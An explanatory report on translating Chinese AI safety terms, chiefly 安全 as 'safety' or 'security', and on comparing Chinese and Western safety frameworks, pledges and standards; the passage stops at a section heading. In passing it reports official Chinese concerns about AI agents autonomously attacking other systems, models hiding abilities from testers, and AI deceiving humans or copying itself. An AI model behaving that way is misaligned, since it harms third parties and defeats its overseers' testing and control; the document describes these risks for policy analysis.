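# Translating Chinese AI safety terms and finding Chinese developers' safety documents

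## What is being compared, and in which language

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models. Like their competitors in the United States, they publish documents about the dangers of these models and what they will do to limit those dangers. Most of the researchers, officials and journalists who want to compare the two sides' promises do not read Chinese, so they rely on English versions from different sources and on whichever documents they can find. A comparison can therefore fail because a translator's choice of English word affected the meaning, or because nobody outside China saw a relevant document.

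### What a frontier safety framework contains

Most such comparisons start from the frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine were American and none was Chinese. The titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but the frameworks are usually built on what the analyst Holden Karnofsky named "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Karnofsky's idea as a rule that if a model has capability X, then mitigation Y must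 be in place.

Comparing two frameworks means checking which risks each developer names, at what threshold it must act, what it must then do, and who decides. The companies in METR's survey named different risks. Meta named cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control.

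Thresholds are harder to compare, even between two companies in San Francisco. In the versions of their safety policies that METR compared, Anthropic set its lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI measured the help its model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set such thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which has made them inconsistent even among English documents.

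Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The verb in these commitments matters as much as the action. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk, whereas xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". English readers easily notice the difference between *will* and *may*, but in a Chinese text it can depend on a single character.

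Safety frameworks often give the least detail about who makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores each framework criterion by criterion, gave Google DeepMind 10% for public reporting of its governance structure. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned only "appropriate" governance bodies and functions, without naming any.

### Two sets of promises

Governments gave these documents a common outline at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, keeps the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable".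 They also promised to explain what they would do on reaching a threshold and to assign responsibility for it inside the company. If no mitigation could keep a risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the summit. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, so the absence of the others did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, days before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

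On 24 December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a Chinese industry pledge called the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium with close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It exists in Chinese and English. In the English text, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier safety. The scope of "safety" in that list is open to dispute.

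Singer finds the two sets of promises very similar, with some identical wording, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. The Seoul text focuses on thresholds and what follows from crossing them. The nearest equivalent in the Chinese pledge is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and no clause commits a signatory to stop developing or releasing a model. Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure security, and they promised safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul signatories did not single out. Concordia AI notes that the pledge has no binding enforcement, although CAICT asked signatories to report on their implementation by 15 March 2025.

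Shared English wording is weaker evidence of shared content than it looks, because a translator may have drawn on the Seoul text. CAICT and its partners issued an expanded pledge in July 2025, printed in Chinese and English, paragraph by paragraph. The English has companies addressing "pressing challenges faced by society", but the Chinese uses 挑战 ("challenges") with no word for "pressing".

### The kinds of Chinese document

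A reader looking for Chinese counterparts to a US framework will find several kinds of document, which differ in who backs them and how binding they are.

| Kind | Example | Issuer | Force | Usual language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | DeepSeek's systemic-risk policy, December 2026 | The developer | Voluntary; the developer can revise it | Chinese, sometimes also English |
| Model card | The description that accompanies a model's release | The developer | Informs users; seldom contains promises | English on international download sites, Chinese on domestic ones |
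| Industry pledge | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | AIIA and the signatory companies | Voluntary, without penalties | Chinese and English |
| Technical standard | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity | Recommended or mandatory, depending on the standard | Chinese |
| State governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | Guidance, not law | Chinese and English in one file |
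| Framework by a state-backed laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Lab with Concordia AI | A proposal; binds no company | Chinese and English |

The word "framework" has several meanings here. In the US debate it normally means a company's own policy. In China, TC260 uses it for national guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version of that guidance as a governance "toolbox" and not hard law. Shanghai AI Lab uses the word for a method that other developers may adopt or ignore. The laboratory has applied the method itself in an English-language risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The expanded industry pledge of July 2025 is also a "framework". DeepSeek's document has "policy" in its title but comes closest to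 what METR would count as a frontier safety framework.

Technical standards carry more official weight than pledges, but many of their clauses deal with other matters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates them, and CSET (2025) finds that the standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. The standards also reach English readers late. TC260 published draft rules on data labelling in April 2024, and China finalised them a year later. CSET's translation of the draft came out in October 2025, six months after the final standard.

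### Features of Chinese that matter here

Chinese writers build technical terms by joining short words into longer ones, without marking how the parts relate. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the three main classes of risk all end in 安全风险 ("safety risk") and differ in the word before it: 内生 (arising from within), 应用 (application) or 衍生 (derived). The official English headings are "Inherent safety risks of AI", "Safety risks in the application of AI" and "Secondary safety risks from AI". The translator added "of", "in" and "from", which have no counterparts in the Chinese. Compounds also show which terms are related. 红线 (red line), 底线 (bottom line) and 基线 (baseline) share 线 ("line"), and a translator who writes "minimum requirement" for one of them hides the connection.

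Chinese has no articles, and its nouns for things have no plural, so 模型 can mean "a model", "the model" or "models". In the July 2025 version of the industry pledge, companies promise to set 符合实际需求的安全风险基线. The English is "realistic security and safety risk baselines", in the plural, but the Chinese could also mean one baseline for the whole company. The phrase translated as "realistic" means "in line with actual needs", and a baseline that meets a need may be stricter than one a company finds realistic.

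Sentences in Chinese policy texts often have no subject. This causes little trouble in a pledge, where the signatories are the obvious subject, but it makes TC260's first principle ambiguous. The principle calls for prompt measures (及时采取措施) against risks to the public interest, national security or human survival, and it could be addressed to ministries, companies or both. An English translator who writes "developers must take measures" adds a subject that TC260 left out.

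That sentence also lacks any word for "must" or "should", as many Chinese policy sentences do. Where writers do mark an obligation, a few expressions carry most of the load:

- 应 (*ying*) lies between "should" and "shall". China's drafting rules for standards reserve it for requirements and use another character, 宜, for recommendations, but in ordinary prose it can be mere advice. The copyright notice in CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024), a report on AI development, has 应注明 ("shall state") for crediting the source. The next sentence threatens legal action, so "should" would be too weak.
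- 须 (*xu*) is a plain "must". Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses it in reporting that the release of some DeepSeek model weights 须经委员会批准, "must have the committee's approval".
- 不得 (*bude*) means "must not". The notice under Liu's article forbids reuse without written permission in these words. In the article itself, however, leading AI companies face a problem they 不得不面对, "have no choice but to face". One added 不 turns a prohibition into a compulsion, and a keyword search for 不得 returns both.
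- 原则上 (*yuanze shang*), literally "in principle", marks a default that leaves room for exceptions. An invented clause such as 原则上不得发布 would mean "as a rule, do not release", with the possibility that someone approves a release anyway. A translator who drops the phrase produces an absolute ban.

### Three sources of English text

An English version of a Chinese document may be an official translation from the body that issued the original, an independent translation by a human translator elsewhere, such as at CSET, or a machine translation. An official translation has the issuer's authority, but it also reflects how the issuer wants to appear abroad. Independent translators have no stake in the issuer's image and can explain their choices, but they may take months and cover only part of the material. Machine translation is immediate, but nobody is accountable for its errors.

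An organisation's official English name can differ from a literal translation of its Chinese name. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes has the official English name China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English drops "research" and puts safety before development. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* observes that the last word of the Chinese name means "network", which suits a loose coalition of existing institutions better than "association" does. Translation software may return either form, depending on whether the official name was in its training data.

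Company names cause a more practical problem. AGORA's English list of the signatories to the December 2024 pledge includes "Beijing DeepQuest" and "Beijing Zero One Everything". Both are fair renderings of the characters, 深度求索 and 零一万物, but the companies' English names are DeepSeek and 01.AI. The list also includes MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu. A reader who searches the list for "DeepSeek" finds nothing and could easily conclude that the company never signed.

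## Anquan: one word for safety and security

Unlike a company's name, which has one correct English form, the word 安全 (*anquan*) can correctly be translated as either "safety" or "security". To an English reader, a developer that promises "AI safety" appears to mean keeping its models from harming people, while one that promises "AI security" appears to mean guarding against hackers. Both developers may have used the same Chinese term, 人工智能安全.

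### What engineers mean by each word

Engineers distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, takes a short formula from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in *此安全非彼安全* ("This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"). Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao concedes that this definition is incomplete. International standards are more exact. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as keeping information confidential, intact and available.

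Safety and security engineers also work differently. A safety engineer looks for failures, design defects, operator errors and situations that a system handles badly, then uses hazard analyses and failure rates to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. A security engineer assumes an adversary who has goals and learns, and uses threat models, attack trees and penetration tests. A car's perception system can be unsafe because it performs poorly in some conditions, even with no broken part and no attacker, and it can also be insecure because someone can break into it remotely or poison its training data. A company that has kept a promise about safety may have done nothing about security, or the reverse.

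Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a focus on national security and criminal misuse. Both names are usually translated as 人工智能安全研究所, and both have the initials AISI, so a Chinese newspaper would have to print the full English names to show the change.

The engineers' distinction by direction of harm is also harder to apply to misuse. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a third party, the harm runs outwards from the system, which suggests safety, but the cause is a person with hostile aims, which suggests security. English usage is inconsistent here; the British government filed such cases under security, while American developers put them in documents they call safety frameworks.

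Chinese is more precise than English about misuse, though. Zhao's Chinese text places foreseeable 误用 (using something wrongly) under safety and 滥用 (abusing it) under security. The paper's English version uses "misuse" for both. TC260's Framework 3.0 adds a third word, 恶用, for malicious use.

### One word across the standards

Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security, and China's national standards cover both. What they lack is a pair of words for it. Zhao's survey of the standards turns up 安全 in the names of documents that deal with quite different dangers:

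| Chinese standard | Term in its name | Usual English | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 20438 (matches IEC 61508) | 功能安全 | functional safety | Failures in electrical and electronic systems |
| GB/T 34590 (matches ISO 26262) | 功能安全 | functional safety | The same for road vehicles |
| GB/T 43267 (matches ISO 21448) | 预期功能安全 | safety of the intended functionality | Danger without any fault, from limited performance or foreseeable misuse |
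| GB/T 25069 | 信息安全 | information security | Terminology |
| GB/T 22239 | 网络安全 | cybersecurity | Graded protection of networks |
| GB/T 40855 to 40857 | 信息安全 | cybersecurity | Electric vehicles' remote services, in-car information systems and gateways |

In most rows, the reader can tell which English word to use from the word in front of 安全. The last row is an exception, because 信息安全 normally means "information security" but the official English titles of these three standards use "cybersecurity".

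The general terms cause more trouble than the compounds. 功能安全 means functional safety, but Chinese has no separate term for safety as a whole, and 系统安全 can mean either system safety or system security. Many Chinese computer scientists use specific compounds for "information security" and "cybersecurity" but plain 安全 for "security". This leaves no separate term for the broader category that includes physical security, supply-chain security and the protection of model weights.

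The ambiguity is worst in the names of newer research fields, because they contain both "safety" and "security". "Safety-security co-assurance", the coordinated checking of both properties, becomes 安全-安全协同保证, which repeats *anquan* on either side of the hyphen. "Security-informed safety" becomes 安全知悉的安全, or roughly "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

### An attack that defeats a safety argument

Zhao's main example involves a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Reviewers test a safety case by looking for "defeaters", facts that would make its central claim false. Suppose a carmaker claims its automated vehicle has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on the car's over-the-air updates and installs software that changes a threshold in the perception system. This is a security attack,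 but it defeats the safety claim because the carmaker designed its mitigations for the software that the attacker replaced.

If the review papers use 安全问题 ("*anquan* problems") for both matters, the reviewers may ask only whether the carmaker's hazard analysis is complete. They may not ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on the software supply chain. They can still ask about the attacker, but the shared term makes them less likely to do so.

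The example is hypothetical, and Zhao cites no accident or failed review that he traces to the word. His own survey gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large, since Chinese regulators wrote separate standards for the functional safety of vehicles and for their protection from attack. He claims only that researchers who know the difference have to explain it again in every document, and that the explanation does not carry over into titles, keywords, database fields and review checklists.

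### The proposal to write 安保

He proposes keeping 安全 for safety and translating security as 安保 (*anbao*), or 安保性 when it names a property of a system. AI safety would remain 人工智能安全, and AI security would become 人工智能安保. Chinese diplomats already use 安保 for the protection of people and institutions, as in the 中秘双边安保联席会议机制, a joint mechanism with Peru's police to protect Chinese organisations there. The word also appears in the Chinese term for a security treaty.

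Zhao considered several alternatives. 安防 suggests burglar alarms, surveillance cameras and door locks, and sounds odd for cryptography. 保密性 means confidentiality, which is only one part of security. 安全防护 ("safety protection") explains the idea well enough but is too cumbersome to build other terms from. 安保 combines easily with other words, giving 网络安保 for cybersecurity and 信息安保 for information security.

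Zhao does not want anyone to rename existing laws or standards. Authors who cite GB/T 22239 should keep 网络安全 in its title and may add that their own paper uses 网络安保 for this field. He calls this a dual-track practice. He also tells authors to give the English word in brackets at first use, to avoid 安全 alone in a title or abstract when the paper is about security, and to tolerate 网络安全 in writing for the general public.

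The proposal helps translators but also creates a small new difficulty. In a paper that follows it, 安全 means "safety" in the author's own sentences but may still mean "security" in the official titles the author quotes. If a paper does not contain 安保, a translator can't infer from its absence what 安全 means, because the author may never have heard of the convention.

Of the three objections Zhao answers, he considers established usage the most serious, since 网络安全, 数据安全 and 功能安全 are already in laws, textbooks, the names of university disciplines and professional qualifications. He proposes starting with new papers, courses and glossaries, where usage is not yet fixed. He adds that the spread of the old terms is a reason to hurry, because explaining the context in a conversation does not fix a database that has a single field for two kinds of risk. He expects 安保性 to catch on if it saves people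 effort and to disappear otherwise.

A second complaint is that 安保 sounds like guards at a gate and not like computing. Zhao concedes this but points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing. He thinks the association with public order is useful now that attacks on software reach cars, factories and infrastructure.

Finally, Zhao argues that safety and security are worth separating even though they are entangled. He compares them to the causes, symptoms and treatments of a disease, which are also entangled but which doctors still name separately. Specialists who analyse safety and security together have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", which becomes a tautology if both words are translated as 安全. Zhao also cites the engineers Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who recommend that safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange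 information at set points.

This last reply is convincing for engineering but less so for policy documents, whose drafters may want the broad meaning. Zhao limits his proposal to science and engineering. Four months after his paper appeared, TC260 published Framework 3.0 with 安全 in the heading of every class of risk, so readers of official texts still have to work out what the word means.

### From "AI security" to "AI safety" in English

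English translators have rendered 人工智能安全 differently over the years. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a paper by CAICT used "security" almost throughout, including in the title, "AI Security White Paper". The word suits the passages on software vulnerabilities, military operations and monitoring public opinion, but it fits others badly. For example, "algorithmic security risks" include algorithms whose decisions nobody can explain, and "societal security risks" include structural unemployment. The translation also describes efforts from Asimov's laws of robotics onwards to make AI "more secure and ethical", where most English writers would have used "safe".

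An English reader in 2019 could easily have concluded that CAICT regarded unemployment as a security threat. Its analysts may have, since they placed unemployment beside national security in the same scheme. The English word "security" appears to settle the question, but the Chinese word *anquan* doesn't, because it can mean either safety or security.

TC260 chose "safety" when it issued the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) in September 2024. SESEC, a European standards project in China that reprinted the English text, says in a disclaimer that the text came from the committee. Several outside writers used "security" instead. The law firm Haynes Boone wrote of "AI-security risks" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and BABL AI titled its report *China Unveils Comprehensive AI Security Governance Framework at Cybersecurity Forum* (2024). A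 year later, BABL AI's report on the second version, *China Releases Updated AI Safety Governance Framework to Balance Innovation and Risk* (Werner, 2025), used "safety", drawing on an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

Some writers use both "safety" and "security" for the same document. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners has a page titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* that gives part of the framework's first principle as "Ensuring Security". TC260's English for the same principle is "ensure safety".

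By September 2026, "safety" had become the standard translation of 安全 in the framework's title. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 3.0" at the opening of "China Cybersecurity Week". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), uses 安全 three times in its opening sentence, in the names of the week, the committee and the framework. The connection is clear to Chinese readers, but English readers may wonder why a safety document came out at a cybersecurity event, because the English translates 安全 as "safety" in the framework's name and "security" in the week's.

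These English titles change from "AI security" in 2019 to "AI safety" in 2024, but both terms translate the same Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全. The change is therefore not evidence that Chinese views of AI risk shifted in those years, though they may well have.

TC260's translators also used more than one translation of 安全 below the title, evidently deciding case by case. The plain-text copy in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) lists "AI's inherent safety risks" as a class of risk, but within that class it describes collecting data without consent as posing "security risks". Another heading reads "Safety and security risks", which almost certainly translates a single 安全.

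### Sorting the uses in Framework 3.0

A reader can do the same with an explicit test of three questions: what is being protected, what it is being protected from, and which word stands next to 安全. If people or their surroundings need protection from a system's own faults or behaviour, the English is "safety". If a system, its data, a supply or a state needs protection from someone who acts against it, the English is "security". If the neighbouring word forms a fixed compound with 安全 that has an established English name, that name settles the choice. Otherwise, the neighbouring word only supports the answers to the first two questions. If the dangers are mixed and there is no such compound, the result is "undecided".

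Applied to six phrases from the opening pages of Framework 3.0, the test gives the following results.

| Phrase | What is protected, and from what | Neighbouring word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全观 | Countries, from threats to their common peace | 观, "outlook", after four adjectives from Chinese diplomacy | Security |
| 国家安全 | The state, from serious harm through AI | 国家, "state" | Security |
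| 网络安全 | Networks and computers, from attackers | 网络, "network", followed by 攻防, "attack and defence" | Security |
| 供应链安全 | Supplies of chips, software, tools and services, from foreign governments | 供应链, "supply chain" | Security |
| 安全对齐 | People, from what a model does | 对齐, "alignment" | Safety |
| 数据安全 | Data, models and people, from mistakes as well as attackers | 数据, "data" | Undecided |

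The first phrase opens the statement of principles, where TC260 calls for a 安全观 that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. The 2024 English version translates 安全观 as a "vision" of "security". The next clause gives equal weight to 发展 (development) and 安全, which the 2024 translators again translated as "security". Independent translators make the same choice. CSET's translation of a government guide to AI standards, for example, has "high-quality development and high-level security". So 安全 next to 发展 usually means the security of the country and its economy, even in a document about AI models.

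The neighbouring word sometimes has to take precedence over the rest of the test, as in 国家安全. The term appears in a list of things that AI may endanger, between the public interest and human survival. The harm runs from the system to its surroundings, so 安全 would be "safety" under the engineers' formula. But the established English term is "national security", not "national safety", so "security" is the right translation here.

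供应链安全 is easy to translate as "supply chain security", but the English can mislead. A software engineer would think of malicious code hidden in a component. Framework 3.0 covers that danger separately, under a heading on components. Under 供应链安全, it describes countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. "Security of supply" would be a clearer translation.

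Of the six phrases, only 安全对齐 ("safety alignment") clearly refers to safety. TC260 warns that if it is insufficient during training, a model will not absorb the rules meant to govern its behaviour. TC260 adds in the same paragraph that people can remove, weaken or bypass the 安全机制 of an open-source model. "Safety mechanism" is still the right translation, because the mechanism exists to limit what the model does. But the threat to it comes from outside, so, as with Zhao's car, a security failure defeats a safety measure.

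数据安全 is hard to translate as either "data safety" or "data security" because TC260 lists different kinds of problem under it. Incomplete labelling rules, untrained labellers, false or biased training data and synthetic data that misses rare cases are faults that make a model unreliable even without an adversary. Data poisoning is an attack. Leaks of personal information can result from weak protection, from a model that has not "forgotten" sensitive material, or from a malicious user. Undocumented sources of training data are mainly a legal problem, which is neither safety nor security in the engineers' sense.

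The usual English for the compound is "data security", as in China's Data Security Law, and that is the right choice for the law. As a heading for this list, it would lead readers to expect theft and tampering but not labelling errors. "Data safety" would hide the attacks. DigiChina's translators used "data security risks" for a similar mixture in the CAICT paper, which included biased training data and unauthorised tampering. TC260's translators avoided the choice in 2024 with the heading "Risks from data", which is probably the best solution in running text. In a comparison that counts promises about safety or security, it is better to keep the Chinese term and sort the items below it one by one.

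安全 is also hard to translate when the AI system itself is the attacker. Framework 3.0 describes an agent that pursues a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack on its own, crosses a 安全边界 (a safety or security boundary) and breaks into another computer system. This is a safety failure for the agent's developer, whose product has harmed someone else, and a security breach for the owner of the other system. The Chinese word covers both, but a translator has to choose one. TC260 lists the item under threats to 网络安全, so "security boundary" is the more likely reading, though a developer's policy might describe the same event as a safety issue.

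### What happens when researchers count the word

The choice has larger effects when a study treats every 安全 alike. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped the vocabulary of AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025. They split the Chinese texts into words with software and a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. Then they moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell into the same window. They scored each pair of terms *x* and *y* with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

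$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together.

The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of 安全 was 稳定, "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different objects: in Europe, a product to certify; in the United States, a system to optimise; and in China, an infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

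The paper translates 安全 in different ways. The appendix that lists word frequencies translates it as "safety" and gives 196 occurrences. The main tables use "Security&Safety", and the discussion says that when China "speaks of security" it means the effect of algorithms on social stability. For the English texts, the paper counts "safety" and "security" separately. The appendix therefore appears to show 196 Chinese uses of "safety" against 154 European and 26 American ones, but the Chinese count also includes uses that would be counted as "security" in the other two texts.

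Guo and Zhang's published window counts allow an estimate of how much this matters. Their scores imply totals of about 7,400 windows for the European texts, 2,000 for the American and 6,200 for the Chinese.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of "safety" | 154 | 26 | 196 (安全) |
| Occurrences of "security" | 93 | 25 | Included in the 196 |
| Windows with "safety" or 安全 | 22% | 14% | 37% |
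| Windows with "safety", "security" or both | 27% | 25% | 37% |

Counting only "safety" in English makes the Chinese texts appear to mention the subject more than two and a half times as often as the American ones. Counting "security" as well lowers the ratio to about one and a half. Much of the gap therefore came from comparing *anquan*, which covers both meanings, with "safety" alone.

The claim that 安全 is a "super-node" tying technical matters to national security and social order has a similar problem. In the Chinese network, 安全 is linked to 14 of the 49 other terms. In both the European and the American networks, English "safety" is also linked to 14 of 49, and "security" to 12. If the two English words shared one entry, as they do in Chinese, that entry could be linked to as many as 24 other terms, depending on how many neighbours they share. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that 安全 has fewer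 links than "risk" has in the American network, and they base their claim on its position as a bridge between technical and political terms. But 安全 scores 0.051 on betweenness, the usual measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, while the Chinese words for "algorithm" and "R&D" score 0.286 and 0.298.

The lists of neighbours should also be treated with caution as evidence of a national idea of safety, because some of the listed words may occur only a few times. Each occurrence of a word falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, which a single occurrence would produce, and 稳定 appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, which as few as nine occurrences could produce.

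Guo and Zhang may still be right that Chinese officials connect AI with social stability more closely than American officials do. Other words near 安全 in their list, such as 威胁 ("threat") and 备案 (filing with a regulator), are compatible with that, but one would also expect them near the word "security" in any language. The Chinese count cannot separate the two explanations. To compare like with like, the researchers would have to merge "safety" and "security" in the English texts, or sort the 196 Chinese occurrences individually and accept that some, like 数据安全, do not fit either category.

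## Which risks "AI safety" covers in Chinese documents

Even when "safety" is clearly the right translation of 安全, a Chinese writer may mean different risks from those an English reader expects. Safety evaluations that a US developer reports under its frontier safety framework usually test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A Chinese company that reports passing a safety assessment has more likely shown that its chatbot seldom produces prohibited text.

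### Content safety, safety assessment and built-in safety

Content safety (内容安全) is the control of what a system says. American companies use the phrase for filters against hate speech, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. The Chinese term covers these too, so the translation is correct, but it also covers speech that the Communist Party forbids. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a research centre under China's industry ministry published a plan in July 2026 to build a test with companies' help. The plan lists six dimensions, starting with content safety, followed by value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

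A safety assessment (安全评估) is a check of a product or service against a list of requirements. For chatbots, it is part of filing (备案), the registration companies must complete with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies that file "should conduct safety assessments" using set methods and submit the reports.

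The term does not specify which risks are covered, however. In Liu's account of DeepSeek's systemic-risk policy, DeepSeek may release a model in the lowest of three risk tiers after 通过适用的安全评估, "passing the applicable safety assessment". That could mean the assessment for filing, DeepSeek's own tests for dangerous abilities, or both. Another word, 评测, suggests measurement by testing. The news site ifeng uses it for DeepSeek's tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the company's mitigations work. "Evaluation" is a natural translation of both 评估 and 评测, so English translations can easily lose the difference.

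Built-in safety (内生安全) is harder to translate, because the same characters can describe a strength or a weakness. Chinese cybersecurity engineers use the phrase for protection that comes from a system's own structure rather than from defences around it. In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses it for a weakness, writing that models, algorithms, data and computing facilities unavoidably have 技术缺陷或弱点等内生安全风险 ("built-in safety risks such as technical defects or weaknesses"). An English reader could mistake "built-in safety" for a feature. The official heading, "Inherent safety risks", makes that less likely. Geopolitechs dropped "safety" and described this class in the first version of the framework as inherent risks of AI technology.

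The class includes models that invent facts, models that hide their abilities from testers, and training data that leads a model to produce illegal information. A company that promises to improve its models' 内生安全 could be working on any of these.

### The 31 risks in the national standard

National standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives the most detailed official account of what a safety assessment covers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, building on TC260's 2024 document, and it took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but the agencies wrote it to support filing, so a company can't easily ignore it. It is meant mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. An appendix lists 31 "main safety risks" in five groups.

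| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Familiar abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | Partly |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | Yes |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | Yes |
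| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | Yes |

Only three of the 31 risks are explicitly political: inciting subversion of the state, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. Others can be applied politically. "False and harmful information" depends on who decides what is false, and the last item in the first group covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

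The first group also has more weight in the tests than its share of the list. A company must collect at least 200 filter keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other 14 risks have no keyword minimum. The company also needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

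No item on the list deals with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the tester would be judging one answer, not measuring how much the model could help an attacker. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

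### What a pass shows

The standard's second appendix describes the tests. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out risky answers, and updates it every month. Testers take at least 1,000 of them and check the model's answers both by hand and with software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further sets of questions, at least 300 in each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% in the second, which includes questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its model decline every sensitive subject, because the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

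The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 20 about disclosing trade secrets, and a model that failed all 20 would lose about one percentage point. The result also depends on which questions the company chose. The regulator also tests models itself. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said he had concluded from talking to entrepreneurs in Shanghai that officials were constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable, sometimes from day to day.

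Assessors also check many things unrelated to political speech, including whether the provider has people's consent to train on their personal data, checks the model for hidden backdoors, keeps separate computing environments for training and public use, and protects minors. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that a service meets Chinese rules on content, data and consumer protection, although CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter demands in such a competitive industry. A pass is almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because assessors don't have to check for that.

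### Sheehan's case that the meaning has widened

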